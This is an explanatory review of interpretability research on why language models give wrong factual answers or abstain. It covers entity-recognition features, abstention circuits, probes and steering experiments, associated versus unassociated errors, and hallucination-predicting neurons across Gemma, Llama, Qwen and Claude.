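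This produced one known-entity feature and one unknown-entity feature for each model. In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the two Gemma models tested, the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also checked 283 songs released after the models' training data ended and ran the same check on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

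| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The features are informative but far from perfect. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-entity feature was active for more than a fifth of songs that the model should never have encountered, although some titles may have matched older text. The features are unlikely to track only how predictable a name's tokens are, even though famous names are easier to complete, because their correlation with token probability never exceeded 0.07 on a large sample of web text.

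Ferrando and colleagues then tested steering on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model abstained on some of them. Adding the direction of the unknown-entity feature raised abstention to almost 100% for all four types of entity, and also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Altering the weights so that no layer could write in that direction greatly reduced abstention. Steering with the known-entity feature made the model invent an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a fictional player named Wilson Brown, but lowered abstention only slightly across the full set of questions.

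The SAEs were trained on the base model, so chat training probably reused a signal the base model already had. Results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker, and in Llama the known-entity feature didn't reduce abstention.

The steering was also very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Its effects can be uneven. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At moderate strengths of the unknown-entity feature, it replied that it had no access to such information. At a strength of 500 it called him a professional soccer player, at 600 it abstained again, and at 700 it asked for the correct spelling of his name.

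### An effect on recall itself

The features may affect factual recall as well as abstention. According to Geva and colleagues, attention heads in the upper layers recall an attribute by extracting it from the subject's hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues found two such heads in Gemma 2 2B. One extracts "Raptors" from "Kawhi Leonard", and the other extracts "NBA". Both heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-entity feature on a known name reduced this attention, and turning up the known-entity feature on an unknown name increased it.

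To test whether any large disturbance would have the same effect, the researchers compared each feature with ten random ones. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models and seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-ranked unknown-entity feature did better. If these features also control attention in ordinary use, a weak recognition signal could cause a recall failure, because the upper heads would extract too little information from a name even though the model has stored facts about it.

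Besides familiarity with a name, Ferrando and colleagues found another internal feature that helps predict errors in the older chat model Gemma 2B. Among questions the model answered rather than declined, this feature tended to be more active just before wrong answers than just before correct ones (AUROC 0.73). In ordinary text, it is active where something is undisclosed or under investigation, such as the cause of a fire. A model could therefore recognise a name and answer despite some internal sign of uncertainty about the fact.

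### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. The company's researchers traced which features raised or lowered others on a single prompt, then changed some of those features to check the result.

The main example asks the model which sport Michael Batkin plays and tells it to answer in one word. The model apologises and replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name. The mention of sport activates features that favour naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switch this group on. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, add to its effect.

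When the question is about Michael Jordan instead of Batkin, features specific to Jordan activate the features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model said that Batkin plays chess. When they turned the same features down on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave odd replies such as "Underspecified".

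The most important case for factual errors occurred without any intervention in the model. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. On the Karpathy question, several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the features for unfamiliar names and for being unable to answer. When the researchers turned the known-entity and known-answer features down far enough, the model declined to answer that question too.

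This is the clearest example of misjudged recognition in a released model. The wrong answer was a sensible guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field. So the model had information about Karpathy and correctly recognised him, but it wrongly treated that recognition as evidence that it could name one of his papers.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. It also presents only examples where the method gave a readable answer. The researchers often had to push features well past their original levels to get an interesting effect, and turning on the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. A handful of prompts can show that recognition errors happen, but not how many of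 Claude's errors arise this way.

### Does Gemma use these features?

Strong steering can change behaviour through routes the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the two features Ferrando's team published for Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering has an effect. But when they set the unknown-entity feature to values it takes on ordinary questions, abstention barely changed. It rose only when they pushed the feature beyond that range.

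Their main test pairs a question about a known entity with a matching one about an unknown entity. It copies the feature's value from the unknown case into the known one and measures how far abstention moves. With $Y(c, z)$ for the rate of abstention on question $c$ when the feature has value $z$,

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_{\text{known}}, z_{\text{unknown}}) - Y(c_{\text{known}}, z_{\text{known}})\right]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

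where $\Delta_{\text{nat}}$ is the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question. Suppose a model abstains on 10% of known entities and 60% of unknown ones. If copying the value raises the first figure to 15%, $\rho_{\text{install}}$ is 5/50, or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the feature carries the whole difference. For the Gemma features, Che and Li found that only a small fraction of the difference transferred. The same kind of test did detect effects for a separate direction that controls refusal of instructions, so the weak result isn't simply a failure of the method.

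Another of their experiments bears on whether the known-entity feature helps recall. Gemma answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name than when it uses a rare alias. If low recognition were blocking access to the facts, giving the alias the common name's feature value should restore some of the lost accuracy, but it didn't. This is evidence against the feature controlling recall in normal use, even though strong steering with it clearly shifts attention.

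Because a single SAE feature might not capture the whole signal, Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average hidden state for unknown entities minus the average for known ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from a question about an unknown entity into one about a known entity strongly affected abstention, but removing it from a question about an unknown entity had a weak effect. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. A single recognition signal that controls abstention would not explain the results in either model. One reading is that Llama has several signals that can each trigger abstention, so removing one leaves others in place, while Gemma needs several to act together.

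Che and Li also mention two other audits from 2026. In one, Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects made-up entities can differ from the one that steers abstention. In the other, Vicentino tried to replicate the original work on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Steering a single feature did not improve calibration, but removing several features at once increased hallucination, which suggests that the features have some influence as a group.

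None of this work tested Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence for that model is somewhat different, because turning the features down reversed an error the model had made on its own. But those interventions were also large compared with the features' ordinary activity, so the same question remains open for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### ConfabQA and the first word of an abstention

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared the model's state before an error with its state before an abstention. Kazei calls any confident wrong answer a confabulation. The test set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema: 143 concern well-known facts, 153 concern obscure facts, and 488 concern events after the models' training data was supposed to end.

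The obscure questions address a weakness in earlier designs. If a test has only easy questions about old events and impossible ones about recent events, a probe that only detects recent dates can seem to detect errors. Small models often get obscure older facts wrong, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, even though these facts were probably in the training text.

Kazei trained probes on the hidden state just before the first word of the answer, to predict whether the model would abstain or give a wrong answer. Each probe had to beat the best of four baseline classifiers that used only information about the question, such as its words, length, date and subject area. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was right 89.4% of the time and the best baseline 82.0%, a margin of 7.4 points. The margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within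 the variation between test splits. The Llama probe had few wrong answers to learn from on recent questions, because Llama abstained on 475 of the 487 it failed to answer correctly. On two other question sets, a probe for abstention in Llama beat its baseline by 18 and 25 points, so Llama's hidden state does seem to indicate whether it will abstain.

To test what the signal does in Qwen, Kazei steered the model by pushing its hidden state once, just before the first word, along the direction that the probe had found. The push away from abstaining was about 1.2 times the typical length of the hidden state, and the push towards abstaining was about 0.9 times. The table gives the results for three sets of 30 questions.

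| Response without steering | Pushed away from abstaining | Pushed towards abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% became abstentions | 97% opened like an abstention, 30% became one |
| Abstention | 77% became wrong answers | all remained abstentions |
| Correct | 93% remained correct | 63% opened like an abstention, 57% remained correct |

Qwen usually abstains with a phrase beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff". Pushing the hidden state along the direction reliably made the reply begin with "As", but the model often then stated a falsehood. Forcing the reply to begin with "As", without changing the hidden state, produced real abstentions at about the same rate, one in three. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins, with the rest following from ordinary text generation. A larger push, 1.8 times the length of the hidden state, raised the share of abstention-like openings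 to 100% but didn't raise the share of completed abstentions.

Pushing in the opposite direction turned most of Qwen's abstentions into errors and left nearly all its correct answers intact. So Qwen generally wasn't abstaining on questions it could have answered correctly. Similarly, when the prompt required GPT-5-mini to guess, its errors rose far more than its correct answers did. In Gemma, adding a vector no longer than the hidden state turned 30–40% of wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 3–20% for random directions. A much longer vector turned 87% into abstentions, but it may also have disrupted the model in other ways.

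Kazei also searched 32,768 SAE features in Qwen's last layer for any that mark abstentions or errors. One feature was active on every abstention, and pushing along its direction changed the first word of all 30 wrong answers tested. Kazei found no comparable feature for errors, and the features most associated with wrong answers tracked topic and phrasing. Kazei concludes that Qwen confabulates when its normal answering process runs without the fact, and that confabulation has no special state. An error marker could still exist elsewhere, because the search covered one layer and one SAE dictionary, which accounted for only about half of the variation in the hidden states. Other researchers have looked for an error marker in individual neurons.

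In this study, Qwen graded its own answers and counted some false statements as abstentions, such as "As of February 2025, there is no United States Attorney General." When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the answers with web search, it labelled 38 of Qwen's 147 abstentions as wrong answers. Under Gemini's labels, the probe's advantage over a classifier that used only the question's words fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. The probe may partly detect a style of opening rather than a decision to withhold an answer. An automated audit also flagged 22 of the 400 unverified recent questions for a wrong reference answer or a false premise.

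### Which response is the default?

Kazei argues that Qwen tries to answer by default and abstains only when something triggers it. This is the reverse of Kazei's reading of the results reported for Gemma 2 and Claude, in which the models abstain by default and recognition suppresses the abstention. Qwen's trigger seems to be a recent date, since all 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after the cutoff. It never abstained on the 296 older questions, and it answered 156 of them wrongly.

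The evidence that Claude abstains unless it recognises a familiar name is direct, because its "can't answer" features get input from the conversation format itself. The evidence for Gemma is weaker. Ferrando's team found features for known and for unknown entities, and the unknown-entity feature had by far the larger effect on abstention. That result fits a model that answers unless it detects an unfamiliar name at least as well. In Kazei's tests, Gemma abstained more often than Qwen and less often than Llama.

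A broader study puts the push to answer first, at least in the order of the layers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference just before its first word as

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $z$ is the score that the model gives to the most favoured token of each kind. A negative value predicts an abstention, and the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. On questions that had no supported answer, $\Delta$ still favoured answering 27% of the time on average, from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

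Nguyen and colleagues then traced the preference to a small share of the attention heads and MLPs, typically about 5%. The components that promoted answering acted in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention acted later and often failed to overturn the preference that had built up. Amplifying the first group tenfold nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying the second even a thousandfold left most unsupported answers in place.

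Some of this evidence is only indirectly relevant to recall. Two of the three question sets supplied a document with information missing, and the third used questions that have no definite answer. Detecting that a question is unanswerable could be quite different from detecting that one doesn't know someone's birthday. An early tendency to answer also doesn't contradict the circuit in Claude, because a model could start forming an answer in its early layers and still decline when no recognition signal arrives.

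Differences in training explain part of the disagreement. Claude 3.5 Haiku defaults to either answering or abstaining, depending on the format. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no user or assistant, it continues with "Pickleball". Models learn to attempt an answer in pretraining, and developers later train them to abstain. In Claude, this later training appears to have made abstaining the default for every question put to the assistant, and recognising the entity then suppresses that default. In Qwen3-1.7B, it seems to have linked abstaining mainly to recent dates.

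Kazei also thinks the differences probably come from post-training. According to Meta's report on Llama 3, the developers found questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues note that Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations, which would fit Gemma's intermediate behaviour.

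Overall accuracy can't explain the differences, because all three of Kazei's models answered 30–32% of the questions correctly. Model size is harder to rule out. Kazei tested a larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but only to see whether its hidden states predicted correctness, not whether it abstained more. Llama may also have been trained on less recent text, since it answered only one of the 488 recent questions correctly, compared with 95 for Qwen. That could explain some of its abstentions on those questions. But recent dates can't explain the whole difference, because Llama also abstained 63% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular entities, while Qwen abstained only 2% of the time. Changing only one model's post-training would be a much cleaner test, and Kazei proposes it as future work.

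### Which errors a recognition gate can explain

A recognition gate is a good explanation for errors like the one about Karpathy, in which the model normally declines questions it can't answer but guesses because the name is familiar. It can also explain why the model declines a question it could have answered, if it fails to recognise the name. And it would explain some fabrications about obscure people, since the known-entity features are sometimes active for names the model never encountered in training.

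Even in these cases, the gate explains only why the model answers, not the content of the answer. Activating Claude's known-answer features made it reply about Batkin, but "chess" had to come from elsewhere, such as the features that make naming any sport more likely.

The gate does little to explain errors in a model that rarely abstains. Qwen's 156 errors on older questions can be explained without a false signal of recognition, because the model apparently had no tendency to abstain that such a signal could suppress. The same is true of base models, which have had no training in when to decline.

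The recognition mechanism also doesn't explain errors on subjects that the model is right to recognise. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got two facts about it right. An accurate known-entity feature can therefore be active while a third fact is missing, stored but not recalled, or overridden by a stronger association, as when a model gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago. Some questions don't name the entity that the model has to retrieve. When asked who was chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, Qwen answered Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt, with an average probability of about 95% per token. Every name in that question is familiar, and Qwen may well have stored plenty about both men. Researchers have to trace how Qwen computed its answer to find out why it produced the wrong name.

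## Tracing how wrong answers are computed

Researchers can test whether a wrong answer comes from something the model has learned about the subject by cutting the subject off from the rest of the computation and seeing whether the answer changes. Cheang and colleagues did this for about 12,300 questions in each of two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Some errors depended on the subject as heavily as correct answers did, but most depended on it much less.

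### Cutting the subject out of the prompt

A model trained on much text about Barack Obama will probably associate his name with both Honolulu, his birthplace, and Chicago. When the model is asked where he was born, attention could carry either city to the final token. Cheang and colleagues suspected that when the model answers Chicago, it uses the same steps that produce correct answers.

To test this, they ran each prompt twice. On the second run they blocked attention to the subject's tokens, so the model had to continue the sentence without knowing whom it was about. They then compared the two sets of next-token probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

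$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log_2\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log_2\frac{Q_t}{M_t}$$

where $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the probabilities of token $t$ with and without the subject, and $M_t$ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if blocking the subject changes nothing and 1 if the two runs have no possible tokens in common. Suppose that blocking "Barack Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%. If all other tokens count as a single outcome, the divergence is about 0.40. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" from 5% to 4%, it is below 0.001.

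Cheang and colleagues call an error associated if its divergence is above the average for the model's correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

The Obama question is only an illustration. The researchers used prompts such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is" to ask for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata. They left out questions about places, because a city and a country could both be right, and about citizenship, because a model can often guess it from a person's name.

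### How many errors are associated

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of errors | 16% | 14% |

The mix of errors changes a lot with the subject's popularity, which the researchers measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. The associated share of all errors therefore rose from about 1% to about 29%.

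These percentages depend on the threshold. Average dependence is a strict standard, since many correct answers must fall below it. An error that relies on the subject almost as much as a typical correct answer can count as unassociated, and a lower threshold would raise the 16%. Divergence also varies continuously, so two errors just on either side of the threshold may be nearly identical, and the labels are best read as the two ends of a scale.

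Another problem is that the test measures dependence on a name, and a model can use a name without knowing anything about the person. For example, an Icelandic name makes an Icelandic father more likely, and blocking the name removes that clue. Some associated errors may therefore be guesses about people the model knows nothing about. There can't be many, though, because such guesses would make associated errors common among obscure people, where they made up only 1% of answers.

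Both models date from 2024, answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly and produced no reasoning before answering. A larger model will have learned about many more people, so if associated errors keep rising with familiarity, they should make up a larger share of its mistakes. This prediction needs to be tested on larger models.

### Do associated errors follow the same route as correct answers?

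Cheang and colleagues next looked for the parts of the computation that most affected the output. They corrupted the MLP computation at the subject's tokens, blocked attention from the final token to the subject in windows of five layers, and corrupted the state of the final token. After each change, they measured the shift in the output with the same divergence.

For correct answers, the largest shifts came from the early MLPs at the subject, attention in the middle layers and the final token's state in the later layers. That matches the account by Geva's team. Associated errors showed the same pattern. The shifts were smaller for unassociated errors.

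Part of this result follows from the labels. The researchers defined unassociated errors as those that change little when attention to the subject is blocked, so blocking it again was bound to have little effect. Corrupting the subject's own state is not a fully independent check, because information about the subject can reach the final token only through attention. If blocking that attention changes little, corrupting the subject's state should change little too. But the labels don't determine which layers matter, so the match between correct answers and associated errors on that point is real evidence.

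Measurements of the subject's state are more independent, because they don't involve the output. In Llama, the hidden states of subjects in associated errors were about 99% as long as those in correct answers. For unassociated errors, they were about 96% as long at the first layer and relatively shorter in the middle layers. In unassociated errors, less of the subject's input to an MLP also lay along the directions that the MLP's weights amplify most, which suggests that training had adapted the weights more to the other subjects.

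Differences like these probably reflect how often a name appeared in training, which is how Cheang and colleagues interpret the lengths. There is good evidence that associated errors are about people the model has learned about, and that it uses information about them when it answers. The evidence that it computes the two kinds of answer identically is weaker, because two answers can depend on the same layers while different attention heads, or different features within a head, select the attribute.

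The final token's state also separates unassociated errors from correct answers and associated errors. In the early layers, these states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 across questions (1 means that two states point in the same direction). By layer 25 of Llama's 32, similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because each state now held information specific to its subject. Among unassociated errors, it had fallen only to about 0.5. The model had little information to distinguish these subjects, so its states remained similar and it spread its probability over many plausible names.

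Weak attention to the subject might cause some of these errors, or it might just be a side effect of the name being obscure. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) offers some evidence for a causal role. Training a model on new facts disturbed its attention to people's names in the middle and upper layers and led to more errors. Adding a small amount of already known material late in training restored the attention and reduced the errors. The extra material could have helped in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that every error with weak attention to the subject reflects missing knowledge.

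### What detectors pick up

If associated errors resemble correct answers inside the model, it should be hard for a detector to tell them apart. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, then tested them on 200 more of each. They compared these probes with simpler signals that don't require access to hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

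| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

At a typical cut-off, the best detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and raised false alarms on 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and raised false alarms on 32%. When the researchers trained a detector on both types together, its AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

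The last row of the table suggests that the popularity of the subjects may explain part of the gap. Page views alone give an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated errors, so a probe could do well mainly by recognising obscure names. This cue doesn't help with associated errors, whose subjects are about as popular as those of correct answers. Comparing unassociated errors with correct answers about equally popular people would show how much of the 0.93 comes from the computation rather than the choice of people. Known-entity features presumably have the same limit, since they respond to familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which examines a family of Polish language models, also reports that familiarity with an entity and reliability about it are distinct inside the model.

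An AUROC of 0.69 is poor but clearly above chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the paper's statement that associated errors leave "no internal cues" is too strong. The paper's title has become more cautious. It first appeared in October 2025 as *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. The version Cheang and colleagues published in July 2026 has a question as its title and a subtitle saying that internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

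Other methods are somewhat better at telling wrong answers from right ones. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) tried to do this for questions on which a model gave the same answer in five attempts. They added random noise to the numbers that encode the prompt and measured how this changed the gradient, which describes how the loss on the model's answer would respond to small changes in the model's weights. They expected a fact learned from many contexts to be stable under noise and a narrowly memorised error to be fragile. Across six tests on two Llama models, their method had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning.

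Stable errors and associated errors are separate categories, but they probably overlap, since Cheang and colleagues found associated errors to be almost as consistent as correct answers. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that their method may flag true but rare facts, which a model may have memorised just as narrowly. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that confident errors and confident correct answers are internally identical.

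A detector can also be applied after the model has written its answer. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states at the answer's tokens, in 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They then blocked attention to the key words of the question and checked whether each probe's prediction changed. It changed for some answers but not for others, and in the second group it usually stayed the same even when the model read the answer without the question. Answers in the first group were more often correct and tended to involve popular entities, while those in the second tended to involve obscure ones.

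Using the distinction improved detection. With Llama 3 8B, the best version raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. An answer's tokens seem to carry evidence about its truth that a probe on the prompt would miss. But Luo and colleagues sorted the evidence available to detectors, and both of their groups contain correct answers as well as errors. They didn't score associated errors separately, so the 0.94 could come largely from errors that were already easy to detect.

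### Training a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to decline questions it would get wrong. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged. They tested it on 200 new questions of each kind. They fine-tuned a second version on associated errors instead.

| Llama trained to refuse | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused | Correct answers refused |
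|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

The model refused 28% of the questions it would have answered wrongly in the first row, but it refused those it would have answered correctly about as often. On 200 questions, the difference is three answers. So the training taught the model nothing about which of its answers on familiar subjects were wrong. It made the model decline more than a quarter of the questions it would otherwise have answered from what it had learned, whether or not the answer would have been right.

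If these rates held for all 12,293 questions, Llama would still give about 2,470 of its 3,506 correct answers, and its errors would fall from 8,787 to about 2,340. That is a large improvement for anyone who considers errors harmful. But about 1,010 of the remaining errors would be associated ones, so their share would rise from 16% to 43%. A developer who tracked only the total number of errors might not notice that almost all the errors removed were of one kind.

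Training on associated errors worked less well, and the model refused only a third of new ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how much the hidden states vary. Unassociated errors have similar hidden states, so a refusal learned on some of them carries over to the rest, whereas the hidden states of associated errors differ from subject to subject. This explanation fits their measurements, but the refusal result comes from one light round of fine-tuning on small models. More data or a different training method might reveal a pattern that associated errors share.

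### Errors that start early and errors that start late

Earlier, in 2024, Yu and colleagues divided errors into early failures, at enrichment, and late failures, at extraction. They tested Llama-2, GPT-J and Pythia with roughly 80,000 fill-in-the-blank statements such as "The capital city of France is". In Pythia, extraction failures accounted for 70% of errors.

Their extraction errors resemble the Obama example. The subject had a strong link to the true answer and an even stronger one to the wrong answer, judging by the similarity of the model's input vectors for the words. In enrichment errors, both links were weak, the subjects tended to be obscure, and the answers were often nonsensical.

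To check the division between enrichment and extraction errors, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's input vectors and kept the cases in which the noise made the model prefer the true answer. They then swapped single MLP or attention outputs between the noisy run and the original to see which ones accounted for the change. Early MLPs mattered most for enrichment errors, and late attention mattered most for extraction errors.

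This supports separate points of failure, but only for errors that noise could reverse. Noise failed to reverse enrichment errors in 86% of attempts, compared with 45% for extraction errors. Random noise also can't supply a fact the model lacks. In some of the successful cases, it may only have weakened the wrong answer until the true one scored higher. As further support, Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the averages they report contradict this, showing slightly more uncertainty for extraction errors (an entropy of 4.76, against 4.54).

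Extraction errors and associated errors don't appear to be the same category. Extraction errors made up 78% of errors in Llama-2, while associated errors made up 16% in Llama 3, though the two studies used different models, questions and tests. Yu and colleagues required only that the true answer reach the top 320 of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens in at least one layer, which is fairly easy for a common word like "France". Cheang and colleagues required the wrong answer to depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. An error can meet the first, easier requirement but not the second if the true answer briefly ranks high at the subject and the model then gives a generic guess.

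*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless adopts the division, listing enrichment and extraction failures as separate causes. Yu and colleagues also used the division to design a form of fine-tuning that strengthens the true answer in the MLP outputs and favours it over the wrong answer in the attention outputs. On Natural Questions, this method corrected 48% of Llama-2's errors when tested with reworded questions, compared with 42% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also preserved 96% of the answers that had been right before, compared with 82%.

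Because the remedy repairs both stages for every error, it can't show whether the two types need different treatment. Results from competing methods weakly suggest that they might. DoLa, a method that picks tokens by contrasting the model's later layers with its earlier ones, corrected 47% of Pythia's errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around tempting misconceptions, but only 24% on Natural Questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that errors on Natural Questions more often come from missing knowledge, which contrasting layers can't supply. The comparison is loose, however, because one benchmark was multiple-choice and the other open-ended.

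*From Architecture to Output* (2026) tests whether such failures require attention. It compares Pythia with a Mamba model of the same size, trained on the same data, that passes information between tokens without attention. Out of 200 questions on rare facts, each model answered three correctly, and both gave wrong answers to the same 182. This is consistent with both models failing because their training data contained too little text about rare facts, even though they compute answers quite differently. But with only three correct answers each, the models could hardly have differed in which questions they failed. The test also leaves out well-known subjects, where a failure to extract a stored fact is more plausible.

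### When one association overpowers another

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, try to follow an error as it develops from layer to layer. They combine several existing tools to draw a network of the concepts active at each layer, with weighted links between them. In their account, a fast associative pathway, which relies on words that often occur together, competes with a slower contextual pathway, which computes the meaning of the particular prompt. In one example, the prompt is about the little-known Elon Ganor, but the words "Elon" and "tech" activate "Musk" so strongly that the model answers with Elon Musk instead.

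They summarise the contest in a score for each prompt,

$$\mathrm{DSS} = \frac{\text{total strength of the correct contextual links}}{\text{total strength of all active links}}$$

If the correct links have a strength of 3 and the misleading ones a strength of 1, the score is 0.75. In one example from a Qwen model, a misleading association with money starts to compete with the correct sense, a river, at layer 15. By layer 28, which the researchers call the commitment layer, the wrong sense dominates and the error is inevitable. Lower average scores were strongly associated with higher error rates (a correlation of −0.863).

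The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Calculating the score requires knowing which links are correct, and the researchers take it from the final layer, where the strength of the links directly shapes the output. A low score there is almost the same as the model being about to give the wrong answer. If a score from an early layer predicted errors, that would be much stronger evidence.

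The examples give some support to the idea of associated errors, since the Musk answer also comes from a real association that the model misapplied. They also complicate it, because "Elon" is only part of Ganor's name, so the answer depends on the subject's tokens but draws on knowledge about someone else. Blocking attention to the name would probably change the output a lot, and the error would then count as associated under the masking test even if the model had learned nothing about Ganor.

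Much of the work also concerns reading a prompt rather than recalling a fact. In a typical item, the speaker is at a concert and sees a bass, and the question is whether the bass is a fish. A model that answers "yes" has misread the context, though it has probably learned that a bass can be an instrument. The researchers did include biographies and scholarly references from a broader benchmark, but mainly to compare their tracing method with others. The models were small, from 135 million to 9 billion parameters. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't causally isolated the two pathways and present them as a hypothesis to test.

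## The search for neurons and probes that mark every error

Errors produced by different computations could still share a component, such as a group of neurons that is active whenever the model makes something up. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report such a group, which is the strongest evidence from inside models for a single mechanism. They argue that fewer than one in a thousand neurons can predict several kinds of error, that these neurons make the model more inclined to go along with the user in general, and that they form during pretraining. Later studies have confirmed that the neurons predict errors, but provide much less support for the claim that the neurons cause them.

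### Finding neurons that predict errors

A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP. For each token, the MLP computes an activation $z_j$ for every neuron $j$ and multiplies it by that neuron's fixed output vector $w_j$. The sum of the results is what the MLP adds to the hidden state. Gao and colleagues score a neuron by the length of its own contribution relative to the length of the sum:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert z_j w_j \rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_k z_k w_k \right\rVert}$$

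If a neuron contributes a vector of length 0.2 and the whole MLP adds one of length 10, the neuron scores 0.02.

To get clear examples, the researchers asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times each. They kept 1,000 that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They averaged each neuron's score over the tokens of the answer, such as a name, and separately over the rest of the response. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else, so that it wouldn't favour neurons that are active for any factual claim or any text.

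The classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. It chooses a weight $\theta_j$ for each neuron to minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \right] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer's tokens and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of an error. The first part measures how badly the predictions fit. The second charges $\lambda$ for every unit of weight, so a neuron keeps a weight only if it improves the fit by more than the charge, and most weights end up at exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons left with positive weights H-Neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B there are only about nine of them, out of roughly 459,000.

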